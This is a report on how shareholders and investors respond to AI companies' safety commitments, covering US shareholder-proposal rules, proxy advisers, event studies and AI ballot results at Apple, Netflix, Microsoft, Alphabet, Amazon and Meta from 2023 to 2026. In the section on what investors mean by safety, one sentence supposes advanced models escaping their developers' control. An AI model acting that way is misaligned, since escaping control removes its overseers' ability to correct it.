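# Investor and shareholder attitudes toward AI safety commitments

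## How investors can act on AI safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence make public safety commitments. They promise to test a model before release, disclose the results and limit who may use a system, and occasionally they promise to delay a release. Keeping these commitments can mean giving up speed, revenue or a product for the sake of safety, and the company's owners bear at least part of the loss. Those owners can encourage such restraint, resist it or ignore it.

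Institutions hold much of the invested money. They include asset owners, such as pension funds, which invest for their beneficiaries, and asset managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which invest other people's money for a fee. Both own large stakes in publicly traded companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic instead grew with private funding from venture capital firms and large technology companies, which negotiated their stakes individually.

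Investors can influence companies by voting on proposals and directors, pressing management in private, attaching terms to private funding, and buying or selling shares. Vote counts and share prices are public, while most private talks and contracts are not, so the public record of investor attitudes mostly shows what shareholders did openly.

### Voting

Shareholders of a listed US company elect its directors and vote on matters such as mergers and executive pay. They can also put a question of their own to the annual meeting. Such a shareholder proposal reaches the other owners through Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that makes companies print qualifying proposals in their voting papers, and which the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.)

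By filing a shareholder proposal, even a small shareholder can put a question about AI in front of every large fund that owns Alphabet. According to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, a shareholder qualifies with $2,000 of stock held for three years, $15,000 held for two, or $25,000 held for one. Each proponent may submit one proposal per meeting, with a limit of 500 words including the supporting argument.

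The company may try to keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot. Rule 14a-8 lists 13 substantive grounds for exclusion, and companies most often invoke "ordinary business", the principle that managers, not shareholders, run the company from day to day. A proposal survives this objection if it raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond daily business and does not micromanage the company. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1992 case in which a US appeals court let the chemical company DuPont omit a proposal to bring forward by one year its phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals. The judges seemed to accept that the chemicals were a significant issue, but left a small change in the timing of an existing plan to management. For investors who want an AI company to slow down, a proposal requesting a report is much less likely to be excluded than one asking the company to halt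 or reschedule something.

Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal would send the SEC's staff a no-action request, asking them to accept the exclusion. For the 2026 season, the staff stopped giving its view on nearly all such requests. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies did not then exclude proposals at a much higher rate. Without the staff's agreement to point to, many worried that proponents would sue.

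Almost every shareholder proposal that reaches a vote is advisory, about 98% by some estimates. State corporate law puts directors in charge of managing a company, and the SEC has long read that law as ruling out most proposals that order a board to act, while allowing those that recommend or request action. The main exception is a bylaw amendment, which can bind the board. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, such an amendment may set procedures but may not dictate a business decision. A board can lawfully ignore an advisory proposal that wins 60% of the vote, and many boards have ignored proposals with majority support. One study that the Congressional Research Service cites looked at such proposals between 1997 and 2004 and found that the rate at which companies carried them out nearly doubled after 2002, to just over 40%.

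A 20% or 30% vote matters to a board mostly because directors need the same voters to re-elect them. Much of this pressure comes through proxy advisers, firms that recommend to investors how to vote. Funds that own shares in thousands of companies rarely want to study every ballot. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. ISS generally recommends against directors who fail to act on a proposal that won a majority. Glass Lewis expects some response, such as meetings with shareholders and fuller disclosure, once support passes 30%. Its threshold on executive pay is lower, at about 20% opposition. Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a law firm's chart of the adviser's rules, shows that Glass Lewis may oppose the re-election of pay committee members who respond poorly to a pay vote with less than 80% support.

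Vote size also determines whether a company can exclude a repeat proposal. It may do so if the last vote fell below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals in the 2026 season. None of those voted on by the time they wrote had won a majority, and median support was about 10%. A proposal that stayed at that level could be resubmitted once, and the company could then exclude it for up to three years.

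The publicity around a shareholder proposal sometimes influences a company more than the vote does. In 1970, activists put two proposals on social responsibility to General Motors shareholders, and neither won 3% of the vote. Within months, the company had named its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social efforts, probably more because of the campaign than the vote.

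Proxy advisers' policies influence which AI proposals win support. Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* leave most social and political questions to management, and support a proposal only where its subject is clearly linked to shareholder value or risk and the company has dealt with it inadequately. Glass Lewis will also consider opposing individual directors after an AI incident if poor oversight caused material harm to shareholders, but harm to others does not count by itself. According to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, the adviser plans to replace its single house view in 2027 with four sets of recommendations for different types of investor, from those who side with management to those focused on sustainability. It could then advise some investors to vote for an AI proposal and others to vote against it.

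At some companies, outside investors cannot change the result of a vote because dual-class shares give some holders, usually the founders, more votes per share than everyone else. If a company has 100 shares, and the founder owns ten with ten votes each while the rest carry one vote each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes and can defeat every proposal. The published percentage also understates support among the other shareholders, so it helps to calculate the independent shareholders' vote separately. ISS generally recommends voting against directors at companies with unequal voting rights, according to Akin's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025), but the founder votes in those elections too.

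### Talking, funding and trading

Large investors often prefer to engage companies privately, through letters to the board, meetings with executives, or quiet warnings about the next vote. A shareholder proposal can start the negotiation. If the company agrees to publish a policy or commission a review, the proponent withdraws the proposal and no vote takes place. In 2021 proponents withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals, a record. There is no central register of the resulting deals, and the parties often keep the terms secret, so a low count of successful votes may miss some of what shareholders obtained. The count may also fail to show investors pulling back from private engagement. In February 2025 the SEC's staff revised its guidance on when a large shareholder that presses management must file the longer disclosure form meant for investors seeking to influence control of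 the company. Zepralka and colleagues write that many passive institutions, which hold shares without seeking control, changed how they engage with companies as a result.

Private funding gives an investor a different kind of leverage, because the company needs the money and the terms are still open. An investor can ask for a board seat, regular information, a veto over certain decisions, or a condition that the company must meet before the investor pays the next instalment. Once agreed in a contract, these terms are binding, unlike an advisory vote. But they may not favor safety. An investor could demand outside testing of new models, or the removal of a structure that lets directors put safety ahead of profit. The company's legal form also matters, since the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

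The simplest way for investors to act is to buy or sell shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and reduces the value of the stock it pays its staff, so managers watch it. But if a pension fund worried about safety sells its shares to an investor who is not, the company keeps all its capital and has one fewer critic among its shareholders.

### What investors mean by safety

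An investor who supports "AI safety" may be worried about any of several risks. One is harm to users and the public, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm or a hiring system that discriminates. Another is legal and reputational risk to the company, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A third is catastrophic risk from advanced models, which could help someone build a biological weapon or escape their developers' control, causing damage far beyond any one firm.

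A share price reflects the money that investors expect a company to earn for them, so legal and reputational risk should affect it fairly directly. Harm to the public should affect it only to the extent that the company bears the cost. If a product does $10 billion of damage and the courts and customers make the company pay $1 billion, investors should account for only the $1 billion when they value the shares.

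Catastrophic risk should barely affect a company's share price. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so a disaster that ruins a continent should lower the price no more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. If investors came to believe that a company ran an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping itself out, the price should fall by about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from normal daily trading. In a worldwide disaster, the other shares an investor might switch to would also lose value. Catastrophic risk can still affect the price indirectly, for instance if public fear makes strict regulation more likely or if cautious customers prefer a cautious supplier. Such a price change would reflect the commercial effects of people's fear and would be a poor measure of the danger itself.

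The Congressional Research Service describes three explanations from the academic literature for why some investors care about harms that prices don't reflect. These investors may accept a lower return in exchange for a better world, or they may think responsible companies earn more in the long run. They may also own a slice of the whole market, so the damage one company does to others reduces the value of their other holdings. This third explanation fits catastrophic risk best, because diversification can't remove the losses from a global disaster.

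Asking a company to give up profits to protect the wider market raises legal and practical problems. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular firm, not as owners of their other investments. Directors who openly sacrificed their company's profits for the wider market would probably break the law, though courts give them a lot of room if they can connect restraint to the firm's own long-term value. If a listed company holds back, private, founder-controlled or foreign state-owned rivals may also expand in its place. For legal and strategic reasons, proponents seldom admit to wanting anything but shareholder value, so the wording of a proposal is weak evidence of why people filed it or voted for it.

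### Reading a share price

Shares rise and fall every day for reasons unrelated to safety. An event study tries to isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing a share's return with the return that investors could have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return. In the standard version, which MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, lays out, the calculation is:

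abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The actual return is the percentage change in the share's value on the day of the news. The market return is the same figure for a broad index such as the S&P 500. Beta is how much the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. An analyst estimates both by fitting a straight line to the share's past returns, typically over about 120 trading days. This period ends before the event so that the news doesn't distort the benchmark.

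A hypothetical company worth $200 billion has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.5. It announces that it will delay a product for safety reasons, and its shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. The expected return was 0.05% + 1.5 × (−2%), or −2.95%, so the abnormal return is −2.05%, a loss of about $4 billion. Attributing the whole 5% fall to the announcement would more than double its estimated effect.

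Even the −2.05% is meaningful only if the news was new to investors. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns of the event, which may be well before a formal announcement. In MacKinlay's sample of 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies, the shares of firms with good news had an average abnormal return of 1.0% over the 20 trading days before the announcement and another 0.97% on the day itself, so about half the reaction came early.

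The delay also has to be the only news about the company in the period measured. If the invented company had published its quarterly results that afternoon, analysts couldn't tell how much of the $4 billion was due to the delay. They therefore keep the period short, often the day of the news plus the next day, which they include in case the news came out after trading closed.

Finally, the effect has to be large relative to the share's normal daily swings. Suppose the part of the company's return that the market does not explain has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical swing, of 2% a day. That part will then move by 2% or more in either direction on roughly three days in ten without any special news. The usual statistical standard tolerates a false alarm one time in 20, so a move would have to reach about 4% to count as significant. MacKinlay calculates that with swings of this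 size, a test on a single event would detect a true 2% effect only 17% of the time, while a test on 20 such events at different firms would detect it 99% of the time. A study of one announcement by one company will therefore usually find nothing significant, whether or not investors cared.

A newly listed company has no trading history from which to estimate alpha and beta. Analysts instead set alpha to zero and beta to one, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay advises doing this only when necessary, because it can bias the result. For the invented company, it would change the estimated abnormal loss from about 2% to 3%.

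## The first AI votes at Apple, Netflix and Microsoft

Shareholders began voting on particular uses of AI before chatbots became popular. In 2019 investors asked Amazon for a report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition software, and in 2022 others questioned Alphabet about its algorithms and Meta about its targeted advertising. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024), a review by the consultancy FTI, counted seven AI proposals at US companies in 2023, all at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. There were 16 in the first half of 2024, and the targets now included Apple, five entertainment companies, the restaurant chain Chipotle and the health insurer UnitedHealth.

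### The unions' proposals

The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, was the most active filer in 2024 and has investment funds that manage more than $12 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Existential risks AI anxiety fueling stream of shareholder proposals* (2024). Its interest in AI grew out of the 2023 Hollywood strikes, when film and television writers and actors walked out partly because they feared that studios would use AI to imitate or replace them. The federation's affiliates include the Writers Guild of America East and unions of stage actors and musicians. TVNewsCheck reports that when the AFL-CIO announced its campaign in October 2023, it warned that "the AI dehumanization of the American workforce" threatened the economy and the middle class.

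The AFL-CIO filed similar proposals at Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, and New York City's pension funds filed another at Paramount. The AFL-CIO asked Apple for a public report on the company's use of AI in its business operations, along with any ethical guidelines it had adopted. It asked Netflix for the same information and for a description of the board's role in overseeing AI. Both proposals allowed the company to leave out proprietary information and to keep the cost reasonable. The AFL-CIO did not ask either company to write guidelines if it had none, or to stop any use of AI.

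Apple and Disney tried to keep the proposal off their ballots. Both sent the SEC's staff no-action requests arguing that the use of AI was ordinary business, and Apple added that the proposal micromanaged the company. The staff rejected both requests in January 2024, concluding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters", ESG Dive reported. After that decision, other proponents could expect a general proposal about AI to survive the objection that companies use most.

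### The votes at Apple and Netflix

Apple (2024) urged its shareholders to vote no. In the proxy statement, the document that sets out the ballot, the board wrote that Apple's policies on human rights, privacy and inclusion already dealt with the problems the AFL-CIO raised, since bias and discrimination were not unique to AI. It also objected that a report on every use of AI would have to cover nearly every Apple product, including Siri and fall detection, and could reveal plans to competitors. The board thought a dedicated report was premature while regulators were still writing their rules.

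Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal on February 28, 2024, but 37.53% of the votes cast were in favor. The figure comes from *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in the voting database of the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of institutional investors. According to ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors*, the supporters included Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund and was Apple's eighth-largest shareholder, and the British manager Legal & General, its tenth-largest.

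Lindsey Stewart, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told ESG Investor that Apple's three largest shareholders, Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway, had probably voted against the AFL-CIO's proposal. Together they held 20.85% of the shares listed in Apple's proxy statement. If Stewart was right and every shareholder voted, about 47% of the other shareholders' votes supported the proposal. Many small shareholders never vote, so the real proportion would have been higher, and quite possibly a majority.

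Netflix's board gave much the same answer as Apple's. It called the request vague, because the AFL-CIO had defined neither AI nor the parts of the business that the report should cover, and warned that a report might expose confidential research. The board added that Netflix already had guidelines for certain AI tools and that its chief technology officer regularly briefed the directors. Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024) quotes the board as also saying, evidently in response to the unions' worries, that AI tools would assist employees and creators "rather than replace their work".

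On June 6, 2024, the proposal received 144,328,782 votes for and 189,038,209 against, according to Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2024). It won 43.29% of the votes cast for or against, and would have passed if holders of about 22.4 million shares had switched from against to for.

Some of those votes may have expressed general annoyance with the board. At the same Netflix meeting, a proposal on shareholders' power to call special meetings won 45.7%, and 17.6% of votes went against the executives' pay. But a proposal to amend the company's code of ethics and report on directors' compliance with it won only 5.6%, and one on "corporate financial sustainability" won 0.4%. Many investors voted for the AI report but against other social proposals on the same ballot.

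### Misinformation at Microsoft

Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so its shareholders voted on AI before Apple's did. In 2023 Arjuna Capital, a socially responsible investment firm, asked the company to report on misinformation and disinformation that AI generates or spreads. The report would cover the risks to Microsoft's operations, its finances and public welfare.

ISS and Glass Lewis, the two large proxy advisers, opposed Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft, arguing that the company had already published enough about these risks and its measures against them. Their opposition was unusual. Cavé and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals that reached a ballot between January 2023 and June 2024, and Glass Lewis backed 17 of them, including those at Apple and Netflix. They found ISS's recommendations for seven of the proposals, and ISS supported all but the one at Microsoft. Shareholders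 rejected Arjuna's proposal.

A year later, Microsoft's shareholders rejected three more proposals on the risks of AI, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. The board had again pointed to existing programs and safeguards.

### Why so many investors voted for a report

A fund manager can vote for a report without claiming to know how Apple or Netflix should use AI. The board still makes the decisions, and the fund gets information it can use to judge the company. Proposals that tell a board how to organize itself attract much less support. In 2024 the AFL-CIO also asked Amazon to create a board committee on AI and human rights. Glass Lewis had supported the federation's requests for reports but opposed the committee proposal, which was among the least popular AI proposals of the season.

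The pattern extends beyond AI. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) found that requests to disclose greenhouse gas emissions or plans to align with the Paris Agreement recently won 30% to 45% of the vote, while more prescriptive environmental proposals often won in the teens or low twenties. Some of the difference probably reflects how much each company had left to do, because many companies that received the disclosure requests lagged their peers, while many that received the prescriptive proposals already met the market's expectations.

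Comparisons with its peers also affected the AI vote at Apple. Google had published AI principles in 2018, while Apple relied on general policies that mostly predated the AI boom. The European asset manager Candriam, explaining its vote in the PRI database, noted that Apple's guidelines did not specifically address the harms AI could cause and that some of its peers had made commitments on those harms. For investors who reasoned this way, the board's claim that existing policies were sufficient was a reason to vote yes. Microsoft could support the same claim with more evidence, and the advisers accepted it.

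This support also showed up in the vote totals because of how the two companies were owned. Apple's largest shareholder held 8.27% of the company, and its directors and executives together held less than 0.1%. Netflix had a single class of voting stock and no controlling founder. At Paramount, by contrast, one shareholder held 77% of the shares, and the pension funds' very similar proposal won the lowest support of any AI proposal that Cavé and colleagues reviewed.

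Apple's next meeting showed that these explanations are incomplete. In February 2025 its shareholders voted on a request for a report on the risks of unethical data use in AI, filed by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit. The request won just 11.57% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc*, even though Apple still had no controlling shareholder and the proposal again asked only for disclosure. The wording may have put investors off because it presumed Apple was behaving unethically. Support for AI proposals was also falling at other large technology companies by then. A request for disclosure seems to need a sympathetic proponent and a visible gap in what the company publishes before a third of investors will support it.

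### Deals without a vote

In 2024, shareholders asked seven companies for a general report on their AI use, but the proponents at Comcast, Disney and UnitedHealth withdrew their proposals before a vote. The AFL-CIO dropped its proposals at Comcast and Disney after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks of AI* (2024). The Comcast text closely matched the AFL-CIO's Netflix proposal, which won 43% of the vote but placed no obligation on the company.

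UnitedHealth's agreement is the best documented. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, withdrew its proposal in March 2024 after the insurer promised a report on its ethical guidelines, governance, limits on AI, and ways to handle complaints. The responsible AI section of UnitedHealth's sustainability report, published that May, described how the company used AI, who oversaw it and which principles applied, and gave details of an independent assessment of the program. An outside assessment goes further than a statement of principles, although UnitedHealth still decided what to publish about it.

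Cavé and colleagues think it plausible that the three companies settled because they expected a strong vote. The timing fits, since the SEC's staff had just refused to let Disney exclude the proposal, and Apple's version won 37.5% of the vote a few weeks later. The companies may also have settled because the request was so small. Large companies were already writing internal rules for AI in 2024, so publishing a summary would have taken little extra work.

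Proponents claimed some success at Apple too. SHARE wrote that the vote led the chief executive, Tim Cook, to announce better disclosure later in the year. But SHARE campaigns for AI proposals itself, so it has reason to credit them, and investors of every kind were already pressing Apple in early 2024 to explain its AI plans. The vote may have contributed to the announcement, but the evidence for this is weak.

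### Safety, jobs and copyright

The AFL-CIO was mainly worried about AI's effect on workers. When the SEC's staff allowed the proposals to go to a vote, Brandon Rees, who handles corporate and capital market matters for the federation, said he hoped companies would adopt AI without harming workers and their families. In its statement supporting the Apple proposal, the federation warned of biased personnel decisions, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and deepfakes in elections. It argued that ethical guidelines could save Apple money by avoiding strikes like those in Hollywood. It also opposed using copyrighted works and performers' voices to train AI without consent and payment, and using AI to replace professional writers.

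Of these concerns, bias, privacy and deepfakes involve harm to the public and belong under a broad definition of AI safety. The rest are about jobs, copyright and the cost of labor disputes. PRI's *AI Transparency Report at NETFLIX, INC* has the same mixture, with more emphasis on lawsuits and the entertainment industry. Neither text covers testing AI models before release, restricting access to dangerous ones or preventing a catastrophe.

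The investors who explained their votes gave different reasons from the unions. Candriam wrote about bias, discrimination and misinformation. The Italian manager Anima said that without more disclosure, shareholders could not evaluate the risks of Apple's AI or what the company was doing about them. Neither mentioned layoffs or copyright. But few investors publish their reasons, and those who do are mostly European and cast only a small part of the 37.53%.

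Proponents also have a legal incentive to write broadly, which partly explains their ethical language. Rinkerman (2025), in *AI Proxy Wars*, observes that shareholders often present AI proposals in terms of ethics and significant social policy. That framing helps a proposal survive the ordinary business objection under Rule 14a-8, whereas a union that wrote only about its members' pay and contracts would risk exclusion.

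The broad wording probably won votes as well. Investors who feared another strike, worried about deepfakes or simply wanted to know more could all support the same report, so we can't tell from the totals how many of them cared about safety. Supporters also didn't have to accept any loss for the sake of safety, since a report would not have delayed a product or reduced revenue. Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft was more clearly about public harm, but Arjuna too asked only for a report.

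### The latest ballots

By 2026 AI was no longer on the ballot at Apple or Netflix. Apple's shareholders voted on one outside proposal that February, about the company's dealings with China, down from four in 2025 and five in 2024. *Apple Shareholders Stunted* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that the campaign group Tulipshare had asked how AI and data centers might affect Apple's long-term energy strategy. Apple asked the SEC's staff for permission to exclude the proposal as micromanagement, and Tulipshare then withdrew it. Boardroom Alpha's *Netflix Inc* lists Netflix's four shareholder proposals in June 2026, which dealt with voting rights, the returns on ESG spending and politicized branding.

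Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) links the 2024 media proposals to the strikes and shows that proponents mostly turned from media companies to technology companies starting in 2025.

AI proposals continued at Microsoft in December 2025, when shareholders voted on six outside proposals, including one each on censorship by generative AI, oversight of the data AI uses and AI tools for oil and gas production. The board opposed all six, and shareholders rejected them. GeekWire reports that two of them, on human rights, each won more than a quarter of the vote, far more than the other four. The two human rights proposals followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology.

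One of the two proposals asked Microsoft to report on how well it checks whether customers are using its technology to violate human rights. It won just over 26% of the vote, and its supporters have filed a new version for the meeting on December 8, 2026, covering the misuse of AI and cloud services by customers such as armed forces. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million the year before. They should be able to try again next year because Microsoft agreed in September to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026), even as the SEC moves to abolish the federal rule.

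## AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, most AI proposals voted on at US companies have been at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta. Glass Lewis found that average support at these three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of these proposals put to a vote reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and the set of proposals changed every year. The fall in average support over two years is therefore a poor guide to how far other investors changed their minds about the risks of AI.

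### The 2026 ballots

The AI proposal with the highest published support in 2026 was about Amazon's energy use. According to Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026), the campaign group As You Sow, acting for a shareholder, and the Catholic investor Mercy Investment Services asked the company to explain how it would meet its climate commitments while AI increased its data centers' demand for power. The proposal won 18.4% support, down from 20.1% in 2025. Similar proposals won 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta.

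The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative nonprofit behind Apple's 2025 data proposal, asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. The proposal received 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet for a report on AI-generated misinformation, and its proposal received 9.3%. Inspire Investing, a conservative asset manager, asked Alphabet about the water its AI development uses, and that proposal received only 1.5%.

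SHARE, the Canadian group that had negotiated with UnitedHealth, asked Alphabet's board on behalf of a church pension plan to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The board replied that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and the proposal won 3.7% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to act before the vote. Its only evidence is that the board cited the new committee in its reply, which doesn't show why the board created it. Some investors may have agreed with SHARE's aim but not its choice of committee, since Glass Lewis notes concerns that audit committees already have too much to do.

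The season's lowest result, at Amazon, is almost no evidence of what investors thought. United for Respect (2026), a group that campaigns for retail workers, asked the company to set up an advisory council on AI and automation. Warehouse and other frontline workers would hold most of the seats, and the council would review the systems Amazon uses to hire, schedule, discipline and dismiss people. Glass Lewis puts support at 0.001% and cites the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards.

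A more likely explanation is that United for Respect brought the proposal as a floor resolution, which a shareholder presents at the meeting itself, and it did not appear among the four shareholder proposals on Amazon's printed ballot. Large investors nearly always vote in advance, by authorizing the company's representatives to cast their votes, so a pension fund that liked the idea of a council could not have marked its support on the ballot. The representatives can generally vote as they like on a proposal that the ballot left out. Amazon has about 10.8 billion shares, and 0.001% of them is no more than about 108,000.

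### Taking out the founders' votes

At the time of the 2026 meetings, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% at Meta. If the founders vote all their shares against a proposal, every vote in favor comes from someone else. With c as the founders' share of the votes, support among the independent shareholders is then at least:

independent support = total support / (1 − c)

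For the two data proposals, this gives:

Alphabet: 12.3% / (1 − 0.529) = 26.1%

Meta: 10.2% / (1 − 0.608) = 26.0%

The calculation assumes that the founders voted against the proposals. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but its totals make this almost certain. Brin, who has fewer votes than Page, controlled about 3.6 billion. The data proposal received 1.5 billion votes in favor and about 50 million abstentions, and about 1.2 billion votes were not represented at the meeting. Each of these totals is smaller than Brin's holding, so neither founder could have cast all his votes for the proposal, abstained with all of them or left them all unrepresented. At Meta, any proposal that Zuckerberg supported with all his votes would have passed.

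Independent support for the data proposal was probably higher than 26%, because c is the founders' share of all existing votes, while the published result counts only votes cast. At Alphabet, shareholders cast 12.37 billion of 14.18 billion votes. Counting only those votes raises the founders' share to about 60% and independent support to about 31%.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* goes further and excludes all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. It estimates that the data proposal had 37.6% support among the remaining shares. This figure is less certain than the others because it assumes every other holder of Class B shares sided with the founders. If some of them voted for the proposal, 37.6% is too high.

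The table applies the simple correction to the main AI votes of 2026. Amazon's results don't need it because the company has one class of shares.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | Published support | Minimum independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Data centers and climate commitments | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet | Data used to develop AI | 12.3% | 26% |
| Meta | Data used to develop AI | 10.2% | 26% |
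| Alphabet | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 20% |
| Alphabet | Data centers and climate commitments | 7.4% | 16% |
| Meta | Data centers and climate commitments | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 8% |
| Alphabet | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 3% |
| Amazon | Worker council on AI (from the floor) | 0.001% | – |

The published vote for the climate proposal was more than twice as high at Amazon as at Alphabet or Meta. After the correction, support among independent investors seems to have been similar at all three companies.

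Most independent shareholders at Alphabet and Meta were willing to challenge the founders over control of the company, but only a minority would do so over AI. On the same ballots as the AI proposals, proposals to give every share one vote won 31.2% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, which means at least 66% and 68% of the independent vote.

Even a quarter of the independent vote is more than twice what the National Legal and Policy Center's data proposal won at Apple in 2025. The subject may matter more at Alphabet and Meta, which train their own large AI models on vast amounts of other people's data. Although the wording was much the same, investors may also have seen the request as less hostile there.

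Founder control can keep a proposal from coming back. Under SEC rules, a company can exclude a proposal that has been voted on twice if it last won less than 15% of the total vote. Alphabet's data proposal won about 12% in each of its two votes, so the company could exclude it in 2027. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the proposal can return, but misstates the threshold.) Because the founders cast about 60% of the votes, the proposal would need nearly 38% of the independent vote to reach 15%.

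### Why average support fell

Most of the drop in support between 2025 and 2026 seems to come from a change in which proposals were put to a vote. Support for resubmitted proposals stayed about the same. The data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) found that climate proposals about data centers averaged 10.9% across the three companies, up from 10.5% in 2025.

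Average support fell mainly because some other proposals received very few votes. If there were ten AI proposals in 2026, leaving out the worker council and the water report would raise the average from 7.6% to 9.3%, close to the 2025 average of 9.8%. This comparison makes 2026 look somewhat better than it should, since the 2025 average may also include a few very unpopular proposals.

Companies' choices about which proposals to put to a vote may also have lowered the average. According to Patterson and colleagues, many companies let more proposals go to a vote after the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most exclusions, especially proposals they expected to do poorly. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* reports that Amazon instead excluded seven proposals, including one on AI services for Israel and the Department of Homeland Security whose earlier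 version won 16.8% in 2024.

A proposal backed by 20% of independent shareholders would receive about 20% of the vote at Amazon, but only about 9% at Alphabet and 8% at Meta. Average support therefore falls whenever Amazon accounts for a smaller share of the AI proposals voted on, even if no investor changes their mind.

The much larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain by the choice of proposals alone. It coincided with a broad retreat from ESG, the practice of considering environmental, social and governance issues when investing. By Westcott's count, ISS backed 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Average support for AI proposals also fell steeply in 2025 and changed little afterward.

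Investors may have followed ISS, or the same political pressure may have affected both. Westcott describes waning interest among institutional investors and pressure against ESG from federal and state officials. At Alphabet in 2026, ISS supported the data proposal, which had minimum independent support of 26%, and opposed the one on misinformation, which had 20%. Even if ISS's backing caused the whole difference, six points among independent shareholders would be too little to explain why average support more than halved in 2025. This is only a rough check on ISS's influence, because the two proposals also differed in other ways.

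A change of policy at a few large asset managers could have had a bigger effect. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold about 15% of Amazon, based on Boardroom Alpha's list of its largest investors. If all three switched from supporting a proposal to opposing it, support would fall by at least 15 percentage points. But Vanguard and BlackRock had probably voted against the AI report at Apple in early 2024, so they may have had little support left to withdraw. Smaller managers may explain more of the fall. According to Patterson and colleagues, many institutions judge environmental and social proposals individually and mostly back requests that are financially material and fit the company's circumstances.

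Glass Lewis puts more weight on what the proponents asked for. It argues that shareholders don't want to override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. This helps explain SHARE's 3.7%, but it explains the fall since 2024 less convincingly, because the high 2024 average already included at least one unpopular prescriptive request, the AFL-CIO's call for a board committee at Amazon.

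Conservative proponents are another possible cause, since they filed 37% of environmental and social proposals in 2026, up from 24% in 2025. Their proposals usually get little support. At Alphabet, a request for a report on viewpoint diversity won 0.16%, and one on politicized content moderation won 0.21%. Westcott calculates that average support for all environmental and social proposals in 2026 was 10%, or 15.2% without the conservative ones.

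On AI, however, the National Legal and Policy Center had the best results of any proponent, excluding the founders' votes. Its data proposals raised the 2026 average, while Inspire's water proposal lowered it. Privacy and the misuse of data worry people on both the left and the right, which probably made the data proposals easier for mainstream funds to support.

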